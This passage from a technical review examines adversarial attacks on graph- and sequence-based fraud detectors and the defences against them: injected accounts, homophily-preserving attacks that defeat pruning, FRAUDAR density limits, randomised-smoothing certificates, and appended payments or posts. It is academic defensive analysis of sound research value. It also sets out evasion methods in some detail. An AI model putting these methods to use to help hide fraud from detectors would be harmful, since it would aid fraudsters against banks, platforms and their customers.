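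The proof is weaker on deleted links. Chen and colleagues concentrate on added links because earlier work found that these do the most harm, and they cover deletion with a brief argument that adding one node can have the same effect. That argument can fail when features cannot be negative, as with counts and amounts. Suppose an account has a value of 0 and a single neighbour with a value of 1.0. Under the mean rule it scores 0.5, and deleting the link would lower the score to 0. Adding one neighbour of value 0 lowers it only to 0.33, and no number of additions can bring it to 0. Being unable to delete links therefore matters most for an account that looks suspicious because of its associates. The fraud account in the first example had incriminating records of its own, so deleting its links would have made it look worse.

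Injection is also effective against nonlinear models, which are closer to working detectors. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, an ordinary GNN's accuracy fell from 85% to 37%, averaged over all the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked graph transformers, a newer type of model in which every node can draw on every other node. On two collections of fake-news graphs, injection attacks that changed 2% of the edges could halve the model's accuracy.

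### Equal budgets, unequal costs

The theorem compares the number of new nodes with the number of edited links, which are different units. Even in the proof, each new account needs two links to replace one edited link, so if both attacks were measured in links, injection would need twice as many. The difference is larger in the experiments. On Cora, Chen and colleagues allowed 60 new nodes with up to 20 links each, which increases the number of nodes by 2.2% but the number of links by up to 23%.

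Counting links is fairer on a blockchain, where new addresses are almost free, but counting accounts may be fairer at a bank, where an account that passes identity checks may cost more than the payments it later makes. The proof also assumes that the new account can always link to the honest account $v$, which is true for payments but not for friendships. It further assumes that the attacker can give the new account features that no series of real transactions would produce.

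### Pruning links between dissimilar accounts

The freedom to choose features also makes injected accounts easier to spot. To make a fraud account look legitimate, the attacker moves the injected helper's features away from those of the fraud account. Chen and colleagues compare accounts by cosine similarity, which is 1 if their features point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. They prove, under the assumptions of their second theorem, that the similarity between the helper and the fraud account never rises as the attacker improves the helper by projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the features in small steps. In a homophilous graph, where neighbours resemble each other, a link between dissimilar accounts stands out.

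A defender can use this by pruning, which means ignoring links between accounts that are too dissimilar. Let $s_G$ be the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the original graph. If the detector ignores every link with a similarity of $s_G$ or less, then by the second theorem

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk}(g(G'_{inj})) \ge \mathcal{L}_{atk}(g(G'_{mod})),$$

where $g$ is the detector with pruning, $G'_{mod}$ is the result of a modification attack that only adds links, and $G'_{inj}$ is the injection attack derived from it. Injection now does no more harm than modification. The reason is that the helper resembles the target no more than $v$ did, so a threshold that removes the edited link also removes the helper's link. Chen and colleagues dismiss as unlikely the remaining case, in which both links survive.

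The theorem also assumes that each node's features identify its class exactly. With two classes, every honest account would have the features (1, −1) and every fraud account (−1, 1). This assumption suits fraud detection poorly, because a single payment between a fraudster and a victim would make $s_G$ equal to −1. The rule would then discard every payment between fraudulent and honest accounts, including the victims' payments that an investigator would most want to see. If features were this informative, the detector would not need connections.

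Pruning still worked well in practice against ordinary injection attacks. GNNGuard, a pruning model, had an accuracy of 83.6% on Cora without an attack and stayed above 83% under each of the five injection attacks that Chen and colleagues tried before adapting them to pruning.

### Attacks that preserve homophily

The adapted attacks include a reward for resembling one's neighbours. Chen and colleagues call the new objective the Harmonious Adversarial Objective:

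$$\min_{G'}\; \mathcal{L}_{atk}(f(G')) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{atk}|}\sum_{u \in V_{atk}} h_u,$$

where $h_u$ is the similarity between the features of a new node $u$ and the combined features of its neighbours. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much harm the attacker gives up for resemblance. A third theorem, under the same assumptions as the second, states that this attack does at least as much harm to a pruning detector as the ordinary one.

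They tested the objective on 38 defence models and six benchmarks. The models combined several GNN designs, some with pruning, with adversarial training and with normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers. The table gives accuracy on Cora under one of the five attacks:

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary injection | Homophily-preserving injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard (pruning) | 83.6% | 83.1% | 40.5% |
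| Best model with several defences combined | 87.3% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| Average of all 38 models | 84.7% | 61.1% | 58.1% |
| Neural network that ignores links | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |

Pruning had given almost complete protection, but under the new objective, models with pruning did much worse than a network that uses no links. Across all 38 models, however, the new objective lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, because attacks that preserve homophily are weaker against models without pruning. The model that held up best under the new attack was an ordinary GNN with adversarial training and normalisation but no pruning.

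The attack also worked on a much larger graph, the academic network Aminer, which has about 660,000 nodes. Adding 150 nodes cut the best pruning model's accuracy on 800 chosen targets from 63% to 23%. The strongest attack without the homophily term cut it to 49%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, argue that the new objective weakens attacks on undefended models too much. Their attack starts each new node as an exact copy of its target, changes a fixed number of features, and links the node to the target and some of the target's neighbours. It learns which changes help by querying the detector, so it needs no surrogate model. They report that it outperforms earlier attacks on six datasets and six GNN models.

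None of Chen and colleagues' six benchmarks is a fraud graph. They cover academic papers, Reddit posts and products that people buy together, which the models sort into between 6 and 41 categories. Attackers can avoid pruning by making fake nodes resemble their targets. Nobody would remove a fake paper for being on the same subject as its target, but a fake account that resembles a fraud account has the features the detector is looking for. A fraudster who wants to avoid pruning may therefore have to make the fake accounts look more suspicious, although the benchmarks cannot show by how much.

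### When fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers

Pruning relies on homophily, which fraud accounts often lack because they transact with victims. A payment graph can be homophilous overall, since most payments join two honest customers, but heterophilous around the fraud accounts.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove that this can reverse the direction of an attack. They study changes to single links in a two-layer linear GNN that averages over neighbours. If the graph is homophilous, only changes that increase heterophily harm the detector, such as linking a fraud account to an honest one. If the graph is heterophilous, the answer depends on how many links the two accounts have. With two classes, the condition for a reversal is

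$$h < \frac{d_a d - (d + 2)}{2(d+1)\,d_a},$$

where $h$ is the share of each account's neighbours in its own class, $d$ is the target's number of links, and $d_a$ is the number at the other end of the changed link. If both accounts have ten links, the right-hand side is 0.4. When fewer than 40% of neighbours share an account's class, the only harmful changes are those that reduce heterophily. The detector has learned that fraud accounts have honest neighbours, so a fraud account looks more innocent when it links to other fraud accounts. A rule that prunes dissimilar neighbours would leave such links in place.

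Real fraud data do not fit this theorem exactly, because it assumes that every account has the same share of neighbours from its own class, whereas honest customers deal mostly with one another. There is also evidence that pruning can work despite heterophily. Chen and colleagues tested their attacks on Chameleon and Squirrel, graphs in which only about a quarter of links join nodes with the same label. On Chameleon, ordinary injection did not harm the best pruning model, which stayed at 62%, but homophily-preserving injection lowered it to as little as 37%. The pattern was the same on Cora, probably because pruning compares features rather than labels, and a node's features are about as similar to its neighbours' on these graphs as on Cora. Heterophily would weaken pruning more on a fraud graph if fraudsters and their victims also had dissimilar features.

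Zhu and colleagues propose a different defence that keeps an account's own features separate from its neighbours'. In their simplest version, a layer gives a fixed weight $\alpha$ to the account itself and $1 - \alpha$ to the average of its neighbours. They prove that, in a homophilous graph, a large enough $\alpha$ reduces the harm from a changed link. In the first example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the four innocent neighbours would lower the fraud account's score from 0.93 to 0.69. The score would stay above 0.5 however many more the fraudster added, because half the weight would remain on the account's own value of 1.0. In their experiments, GNNs with this design performed up to 40% better under attack than standard ones.

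This defence is well suited to guarding against attackers who can only add data, because they cannot rewrite the account's own records. But it works only while the account's own value stays high, and a fraudster can lower a value based on means or shares by also adding harmless payments.

### When additions change the evidence

A detector may be right to change its decision after a large attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, argue that changing a few links can change what a node is, or at least what the graph implies about it. Most nodes have few links, so an attack that is small relative to the graph can replace most of a node's neighbourhood.

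They tested this on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes, two classes and about four links per node. Because they had generated the graphs themselves, they could calculate the most likely class of any node from its features and links. They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed. The answer depended on how informative the features were:

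| Links added to the node | Weak features | Strong features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 3.4% |
| Its number of links plus two | 99.4% | 9.1% |

The best possible classifier is right 68% of the time with the weak features alone and 99% of the time with the strong ones. Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its original prediction after the most likely class has changed. All the GNNs they tested did this, so part of what researchers measure as robustness may be a failure to respond to evidence.

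The objection applies only partly to fraud. A laundered payment remains laundered however many honest contacts the account acquires later, so additions do not change the correct classification. They can, however, prevent any detector from finding it from the graph. When features are weak, a few added links would mislead even an ideal detector if it assumed that all links occurred naturally. Because a bank's records are dated, it can score an account as it stood before the new links appeared, or treat a sudden burst of innocent contacts as suspicious in itself.

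### Node degree and changes to features

New payments also change the features of the accounts that make them, and this affects their neighbours' scores. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, work out where such changes do the most damage. Their attacker can alter the features of every node in the graph, subject to a limit $\gamma$ on the sum of the squared changes, and wants to shift the output of a linearised GNN as far as possible. The best attack is

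$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\|\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\|_2}\;w_1^T.$$

The vector $w_1$ is the combination of features to which the model's weights respond most strongly, and it is the same for every node. The fraction determines how much each node changes. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the node degrees, each counted as the node's number of links plus one. The size of the change is therefore proportional to the square root of the degree, so a node with 99 links should change five times as much as one with three. Mafi and colleagues conclude that degree is the fundamental graph property that governs vulnerability to feature changes.

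They also derived a form of adversarial training from this formula. On Cora, it raised accuracy under their own attack from 16% to 41% and lowered accuracy on clean data by half a percentage point. They did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

The result has limited relevance to a fraudster, who controls few accounts and usually wants to protect one of them. Mafi and colleagues adapt it to an attacker with access to only some nodes, but do not prove that this version is optimal. They show that, for a single target, the strength of the connection between each controlled node and the target replaces degree. In a one-layer model, that strength is $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_t}$, where $\tilde{d}_v$ and $\tilde{d}_t$ are the degrees of the controlled node and the target. It falls as the controlled node gains links, so a new helper account linked only to the fraud account has about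 seven times as much influence on it as a neighbour with 99 links.

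## Proven limits on what additions can achieve

The theorems above compare kinds of attack, but a bank or review site cannot use them to work out how many additions its own detector can withstand. Researchers have proved limits of that kind for a method that searches for dense groups of accounts and for individual decisions by GNNs.

### Fake reviews and the density of a block

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) studies sites where users create links by reviewing products or following other users. Businesses pay a fraudster for such links. The fraudster uses the same accounts for many of these customers, so the fake links form an unusually dense block between accounts and customers. To look normal, the accounts also review honest products, a tactic known as camouflage. The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works (a white-box attack) and knows the whole graph.

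Their algorithm gives any block $S$ of users and products a density score:

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{(i,j) \in E,\; i,j \in S} c_{ij}\Big), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of links, $a_i$ is any prior suspicion about user or product $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of a link from user $i$ to product $j$. Product $j$ has $d_j$ links in total. Popular products attract many reviews without any fraud, so links to them count for less. With natural logarithms, a review has a weight of 0.33 if the product has 15 reviews and 0.14 if the product has 995.

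Camouflage cannot lower this score. Camouflage links run from fake accounts to honest products outside the block, so the sum does not include them. The weights inside the block depend only on how many links the paying customers have received, which camouflage doesn't change. The result resembles the guarantee for monotone detectors, and it also depends on the choice of formula. If the weight fell with the number of reviews a user had written, a fake account could dilute its paid reviews by adding thousands of honest ones.

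To find the densest block, the algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the user or product whose removal leaves the highest score. It returns the best block that it passes through, $\hat S$. Hooi and colleagues prove that $\hat S$ has at least half the highest possible score, so no block anywhere can score more than $2g(\hat S)$. It follows, if every $a_i$ is zero, that a block of $m_0$ fake accounts and $n_0$ customers can contain at most

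$$2(m_0 + n_0)\, g(\hat S)\, \log\!\Big(\frac{m_0}{\lambda} + 5\Big)$$

fake links. The proof assumes that at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's links are fake. Hooi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one half, reasoning that a business would not pay for too few reviews to make a difference.

One of Hooi and colleagues' datasets contains about 90,000 TripAdvisor reviews by 82,000 users. The whole graph scores roughly 0.2. If $g(\hat S)$ were also 0.2, 50 fake accounts could write at most about 280 reviews for 100 customers, or fewer than three per customer. They report a stricter limit, a density below 2%, which would be less than one fake review per customer.

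However, the limit rises with the number of accounts, and an add-only attacker may be able to create more. Suppose a business with 50 honest reviews buys 50 fake ones, each from a new account that reviews nothing else. That block scores 0.21, about the same as the whole graph, so its score does not make it stand out. FRAUDAR therefore limits how many fake reviews each account can write, and the fraudster's budget then depends on the price of accounts. The limit is also looser for a popular business that buys only a few reviews. If $\lambda$ were 1% instead of 50%, 50 accounts could write about 80% more fake reviews.

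Some fraudsters take over honest people's accounts instead of creating their own. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, by Hooi, Shin and colleagues, calls the camouflage of these accounts "organic" because it consists of the owner's real activity. The proof still applies, since the score ignores links to honest products whoever made them. In a test on Amazon reviews, FRAUDAR detected hijacked accounts about as well as newly created ones, with an F1 score above 95% once the fake block was at least 4% dense. Other evidence becomes less useful, because the account's age, profile and past reviews all look genuine and so give little basis for a high $a_i$. The site also can't close the account without punishing its owner.

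### Certificates from random changes and a vote

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given decision. Such proofs are difficult for GNNs because a new link affects the score through several layers of learned functions. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) avoid analysing those layers by using randomised smoothing in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. They make many copies of the graph, deleting each existing link with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing link with probability $p_+$. The GNN classifies the account in each copy, and the majority vote becomes the decision.

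The proof is simplest when the noise only deletes links. Suppose that $p_-$ is 0.8 and that a fraudster adds $r$ links. In a share $0.8^r$ of the copies, the noise deletes all the new links, so what remains is a copy that the original graph could have produced. If a share $p$ of the original's copies vote "fraud", the decision is safe as long as

$$p \cdot p_-^{\,r} > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Even a unanimous vote can therefore certify only three additions, because $0.8^3$ is 0.51 and $0.8^4$ is 0.41.

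Deletions have no such ceiling. If an attacker deletes $r$ links, the noisy copies of the changed graph match the noisy copies of the original in which the noise deleted the same links. Their majority vote is guaranteed not to change if $1 - p < p_-^{\,r}/2$, where $p$ is the winning class's share of the original votes and $p_-$ is the probability that the noise deletes a given link. For 18 deletions, the winning class needs about 99.1% of the original votes, which a confident model can achieve.

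Bojchevski and colleagues certify additions and deletions separately. They tested this on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in which each feature records whether a paper contains a certain word. The table gives the largest number of word changes that they could certify, averaged over the papers:

| Noise | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 10%, add 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
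| Delete 60%, add 1% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Delete 80%, add 1% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Delete 80%, add none | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Added links were the hardest changes to certify. Papers in this network have about six links on average, so a few new links to papers of another class can outweigh the old ones. The researchers conclude that none of the models they tested is really robust, especially to changes in links.

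Against an add-only attacker, though, the deletion figures may matter more, because a bank often examines a graph that already contains the fraudster's additions. Deleting those links would restore the clean graph. If the bank can certify a decision against 18 deletions, removing any 18 of the links it now sees would not change that decision. Bojchevski and colleagues recommend deletion-only noise for this reason. The bank could then accept certified "legitimate" decisions and look more closely at the others.

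These guarantees hold with 99% confidence and are based on a million random copies, which took about half a second of computing per paper.

### Certificates for new accounts

Deleting individual links works badly against injected accounts. If a fraudster adds ten accounts with five links each, noise that deletes 80% of links removes all 50 in about one copy in 70,000. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, also delete whole nodes, so one random deletion can remove all of an injected account's links. If the noise deletes each node with probability $p_n$ and each link with probability $p_e$, the chance that it removes every link of $\rho$ new accounts, with up to $\tau$ links each, is at least

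$$\tilde p = \big(p_n + (1-p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}.$$

The decision is safe if $\tilde p\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up. With $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$, $\tilde p$ is 0.91 for ten accounts with five links each, so a lead of just over ten percentage points is enough. No decision can be certified once $\tilde p$ falls to one half, which takes 72 accounts in this example.

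Lai and colleagues tested evasion attacks on Cora-ML and Citeseer, another network of scientific papers. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and that no attack within the budget can change. Each figure is the best from several noise settings:

| Graph and links per new node | No attack | Certified, 3 new nodes | Certified, 10 new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 5 links | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
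| Cora-ML, 10 links | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| Citeseer, 5 links | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Citeseer, 10 links | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Smoothing that deletes only links could not certify any predictions against three new nodes, although without an attack it was more accurate than smoothing with node deletion, at 80.9% on Cora-ML and 70.5% on Citeseer. With five links per new node, smoothing with node deletion certified predictions against an average of about 101 new nodes on Cora-ML and 32 on Citeseer.

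The model is robust largely because it makes little use of the graph. When $p_n$ is 0.9, the noise removes all of an account's links in at least 90% of the copies, and in those copies the GNN has to classify the account from its own features alone. Lai and colleagues accept a noise setting only if the smoothed model is still more accurate than a network that uses no links. This test may be harder to pass in fraud detection, where the evidence is often in the connections. The proof also assumes that new accounts leave the features of existing accounts unchanged. A payment from a helper account breaks that assumption if the detector uses the total or number of payments received as a feature.

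The method gives weaker guarantees against poisoning, where every random copy requires its own trained model. With ten new nodes of five links each, certified accuracy was 55% on Cora-ML and 43% on Citeseer. These figures also hold only if the attacker at most doubles any node's number of links, a condition that would exclude many attacks protecting a new account that has few payments.

Using fake users to influence recommendations is closer to fraud. On MovieLens, a set of film ratings by 943 people, the smoothed system recommended ten films to each person, and 21% of those films were ones the person had rated in the test data. With ten fake users who each rated up to ten films, the guaranteed share was only 1.8%.

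A low guarantee doesn't mean that a successful attack exists. When an attack added 50 nodes to Cora-ML while preserving homophily, an ordinary GNN's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.4%. One smoothed model kept an accuracy of 80.8%, even though it could not certify a single node against that many additions.

### Protecting many decisions at once

Certificates for single nodes let the attacker design a new graph for each target, but a real gang has to hide all its accounts in the same graph. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, use this to prove more. They assume the worst case, in which any message that reaches a target from an injected node changes the GNN's vote. If $E_v$ is the event that such a message reaches target $v$ in a random copy, its decision is safe when

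$$P(E_v) < \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B).$$

A link that the attacker adds near one target is often too far from another to affect it. The method therefore looks for the additions, within the attacker's limit, that could change the most decisions. An exact search would be too slow, so the method solves an easier problem that never underestimates the damage. When the number of injected nodes was 5% of the size of Citeseer, the share of decisions certified rose from 0% to 81.2%, and the final step took less than a minute to compute.

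This guarantee is much less useful against a fraudster who wants to hide a single account. It covers how many decisions stay the same but not which ones, and with one target it reduces to the single-node certificate, which certified nothing in this test. A bank would also have to apply it to its flagged accounts alone, because if it certified 81.2% of all accounts, every fraud account could be among the remaining 18.8%.

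Newer methods give guarantees that hold with certainty instead of 99% confidence. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) covers any mixture of changes to links, nodes and features within a budget, and reports better results than earlier certificates for links or nodes alone. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives a similar guarantee against poisoning by dividing the training graph into parts, training a separate classifier on each and taking a vote. If 60 classifiers vote "fraud" and 40 vote "legitimate", an attack that flips nine of the fraud votes still leaves a majority of 51 to 49. The defence therefore depends on dividing the graph so that each addition affects as few classifiers as possible.

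### Exact verification on Amazon and Yelp

Smoothing can fail to certify a decision that is in fact safe. Exact verification settles the matter for a stated set of changes, and it does so for the original GNN without adding noise or a vote. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, present a program called GNNev that does this for GNNs with sum, mean or maximum aggregation. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied query-based injection.)

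The user first lists the links that the attacker may add or delete. GNNev represents each possible change as a yes-or-no variable and the GNN's calculations as constraints. If $E$ and $\tilde E$ are the links before and after the attack, the budget is

$$|E \setminus \tilde E| + |\tilde E \setminus E| \le \Delta.$$

A solver then looks for changes within the budget that give another class a score at least as high as the current one. Any changes it finds are a working attack, and the decision is safe if it proves that none exist. GNNev starts with the GNN's last layer and adds earlier layers only when necessary, since each one brings in many more neighbours.

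Liu and colleagues applied GNNev to two fraud detection graphs, one with 11,944 Amazon users and the other with 45,954 Yelp reviews. They ran it on only 1,000 nodes from each graph, with a limit of five minutes per node. They chose nodes that the GNN classified correctly and that had between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps. The 200-node limit excludes the best-connected accounts, such as one that has reviewed a very popular product.

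In the tests of additions, the attacker could add only one randomly selected missing link into each node. GNNev finished every such case on Amazon and Yelp within the time limit, but it slows down considerably as the list of possible changes grows, and it cannot add new nodes. A successful attack is therefore conclusive, but a "safe" result proves little about a fraudster who can choose any link or open new accounts.

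GNNev found such attacks, including one in which a single new link made the GNN classify a fraudulent Amazon user as legitimate. Across the datasets, which also included citation networks and molecules, most decisions that changed did so within three additions or deletions. On Amazon, GNNs that used mean aggregation were the least robust to added links, even though they were the most accurate without an attack (97.6%). Changing only the length of the username, within a range of 1 to 10, also reversed the decision for 29.1% of the Amazon nodes under mean aggregation. An attacker who can only add data may be unable to rename an old account but can choose any name for a new one.

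### Certified budgets and the scale of real fraud

The largest block that FRAUDAR found suggests how many links fraudsters can add. In a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users, the block contained 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts that they followed, with 68% of all possible links present. That is nearly 12 million follows, or about 2,900 per follower. Hooi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 57% of the followers were fraudulent, suspended or deleted, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users. Many had advertised services that sold followers.

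Fraudsters who can create thousands of accounts, as on a social network or a blockchain, can easily exceed the certified budgets for injected nodes. On Cora-ML, the average certified budget is 101 new nodes with five links each, or about 500 links. A larger graph would not raise this budget, because $\tilde p$ depends on the number of new accounts and their links, not on the size of the graph. FRAUDAR can catch these fraudsters if they reuse their accounts heavily, but not if they use each account once.

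Certificates are more promising for banks, where every new account has to pass an identity check. The best ones cover attacks that use ten helper accounts with five links each, which could be a serious expense for a lone fraudster. However, those figures come from citation networks with six or seven classes. Fraud is rare in a bank's data, so certified accuracy would be as poor a measure there as ordinary accuracy.

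## Experiments on payment and activity histories

Most of the certificates above come from networks of scientific papers, but researchers have also attacked detectors trained on the histories of real bank clients and platform users. These experiments show how many records an attacker had to add, how much money got past the detectors and, in some cases, whether a defender could spot the added records.

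### Appending payments compared with replacing them

Fursov and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of attacks that add payments to the end of a client's history. Their data came from three financial institutions, and histories averaged 43 to 268 payments, depending on the dataset. In the datasets called Age 1 and Age 2, the model predicted which of four age groups a client belonged to. In the other two, it predicted whether a client would leave the bank or default on a loan, and none of the tasks was fraud detection.

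In the main tests, the target and the surrogate were both recurrent neural networks, which process a history one payment at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier payments. The attacker chose payments in one of two ways.

The gradient attack starts from the row of numbers $e$ that represents a payment's merchant code inside the surrogate. It shifts that row in a direction that increases the surrogate's error $\mathcal{L}$,

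$$e' = e + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}),$$

and then picks the real merchant code whose row is closest to $e'$. The sampling attack uses a generative model that has learned to fill gaps in payment histories, much as a language model fills in missing words. The model proposes many plausible versions of the history, and the attacker keeps the one that misleads the surrogate most.

Each attack has a version that replaces existing payments, which no bank client could do, and a version that only appends new ones. The table compares the two versions of the gradient attack, with the average number of payments replaced or added in brackets:

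| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Predictions unchanged after replacing | Predictions unchanged after appending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 56% | 49% (1.8) | 47% (4) |
| Age 2 | 66% | 21% (3.5) | 19% (4) |
| Client leaving | 67% | 47% (8.7) | 46% (4) |
| Loan default | 86% | 67% (8.4) | 44% (6) |

Fursov and colleagues use "accuracy" for their figures after the attack, but these figures are the percentage of predictions that the attack left unchanged. They therefore start from 100%, whatever the model's accuracy was before the attack.

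On this measure, appending worked at least as well as replacing on all four datasets. On the loan data, it worked much better with fewer changes. Fursov and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a history. That would favour an attacker who can only add to the end, as a fading average does.

Appending payments was weaker than replacing them when the attacker had full knowledge of the target. Replacing left between 0% and 9% of predictions unchanged, while appending left 0% on Age 1, 5% on Age 2, 14% on the loan data and 35% on the data on clients leaving. The add-only restriction therefore weakened white-box attacks more than attacks that relied on a surrogate.

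Choosing plausible payments did not make the attacks much weaker. When a language model filtered out unlikely merchant codes, the replacement attack left 20% of Age 2 predictions unchanged, compared with 21% without the filter. The best appending attack on Age 2, a sampling attack that chose payments one at a time, changed 88% of predictions with only two added payments.

In the main black-box tests, only that result supports the paper's summary claim that changing no more than two payments on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. The other attacks that made about two changes altered 38% to 75% of predictions.

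The size of the added payments seemed to matter little. Fursov and colleagues appended one payment to each Age 1 history and varied the limit on its amount from 300 to 100,000. Between 1% and 20% of predictions stayed the same, with no steady trend, although the attack did somewhat better with limits of 3,000 or more. These figures are weak evidence that evasion is cheap, because they are hard to reconcile with the main results, where appending four payments left 47% of predictions on the same dataset unchanged.

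An attacker may also not know what type of network the bank uses. Results were mixed when the surrogate and the target had different designs, although the paper reports that attacks became markedly weaker. With a convolutional surrogate, which gives no special weight to the end of a history, and a recurrent target, four appended payments left 80% of Age 2 predictions unchanged. On Age 1, only 30% of predictions were unchanged, making the attack stronger than the one with matching designs.

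Long histories were harder to attack and needed more additions, as the arithmetic of dilution would suggest.

These figures also do not measure successful evasion, because they count every changed prediction, including those that corrected a mistake. The age models were wrong about at least a third of clients before any attack, so many of their predictions may have been easy to change.

### Spotting the appended payments

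Fursov and colleagues also trained a separate recurrent network to distinguish attacked histories from untouched ones. Half of its examples were attacked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, replacing payments | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| Gradient, replacing payments | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
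| Sampling, appending payments | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Gradient, appending payments | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

Appending payments was about as effective as replacing them but much easier to detect. On Age 1, when the sampling attack replaced about 13 payments per history, the network could do no better than guess which histories had been altered. When the same kind of attack appended only two payments, the network was right 99.8% of the time.

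The choice of merchants explains part of this. The appending version of the gradient attack used only 8% of the available merchant codes, and only 11% of its added payments had a code that already appeared in the client's history. But the network also detected the sampling attack, which used a much wider range of codes and had a familiar one in 58% of its added payments. The position of the payments may have made them detectable, because the network could learn to focus on the last few entries. They might be harder to detect in the middle of the history, where they would end up if the client then went on spending as usual, but Fursov and colleagues did not test this.

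The network would still raise many false alarms, because real attackers would be rare. If one client in 1,000 appended payments to deceive the model, and the network correctly classified 98.6% of both attacked and honest histories (its overall accuracy for the sampling attack on Age 2), it would flag about 14 honest clients for every attacker it caught. The bank could use such a network to choose which accounts to check, but not to block accounts automatically.

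The other defence was adversarial training, in which a detector is trained on attacked examples with their correct labels. On Age 2, adding about 15,000 attacked histories to the training data made the model robust against most of the attacks. The sampling attack still worked, though less well. In both defences, the defender had examples of the attack to learn from, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

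### Adding one post to a user's history

Review sites and social networks also analyse histories, but the entries are texts. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) tested whether adding one new post to the end of a user's history could reverse a detector's decision. The experiments used 3,940 Yelp reviewers, about half of whom Yelp's own software had classified as fraudulent, and 794 Wikipedia editors, half of them vandals. The two detectors were a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which summarises each post and then the sequence of summaries, and the part of Facebook's TIES system that analyses activity over time.

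PETGEN is a text generator that learns to do several things at once. It tries to reverse the detector's decision, imitate the user's style, stay on a given topic and follow on from the user's last three posts. In the black-box tests, it learned from a surrogate trained to copy the target's decisions. He and colleagues compared it with several other attacks, including one that simply reposted something the user had written before on a similar topic:

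| Detector and site | F1 before | F1 after, white-box | F1 after, black-box | Correct decisions reversed, white-box | Correct decisions reversed, black-box | Reversed by reposting, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia | 60.1% | 47.4% | 51.1% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 21.3% |
| HRNN, Yelp | 63.6% | 55.0% | 53.0% | 21.2% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| TIES, Wikipedia | 61.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% | 24.0% | 33.0% | 16.3% |
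| TIES, Yelp | 68.6% | 50.1% | 55.4% | 35.8% | 19.7% | 11.5% |

One post reversed between a fifth and just over a third of correct decisions. On Wikipedia, reposting an old text reversed 21.3% of the HRNN's correct decisions, compared with 27.0% for PETGEN, so much of the effect did not depend on clever writing. The detectors were also weak before the attack, and a small change can reverse a decision close to the threshold.

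In experiments by He et al., the black-box attack lowered the HRNN's F1 score on Yelp more than the white-box attack did. This contradicts their conclusion that black-box attacks always lower the score less.

The reversals include honest users whom the detector reclassified as malicious, so the table does not show how many fraudulent reviewers escaped. The black-box attack on TIES with Wikipedia data reversed a third of the correct decisions, but the F1 score fell by only about four percentage points, which suggests that the new posts also corrected many wrong decisions.

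A fake reviewer's new post also has to express the opinion the customer is paying for. On Yelp, 70.8% of the generated posts had the same positive or negative tone as the real post they stood in for. The other 29% might have praised a restaurant that the reviewer was supposed to criticise, or the reverse.

He and colleagues tested no defence. They asked two people to compare 50 pairs of posts, each with one post by PETGEN and one by an earlier generator, Malcom. The raters found 40% of the pairs equally realistic and preferred PETGEN's post in 58% of the rest. The comparison shows a modest improvement over Malcom, but it did not test whether a moderator could tell PETGEN's posts from real ones. PETGEN dates from 2021, and a fraudster could now get much more fluent text from an ordinary language model.

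### When the added record is the fraud

In the experiments so far, the attacker adds harmless records to hide something else, but in payment fraud the added record is often the crime itself. A thief who takes over an honest customer's account starts with an innocent history and has to add a theft that fits it.

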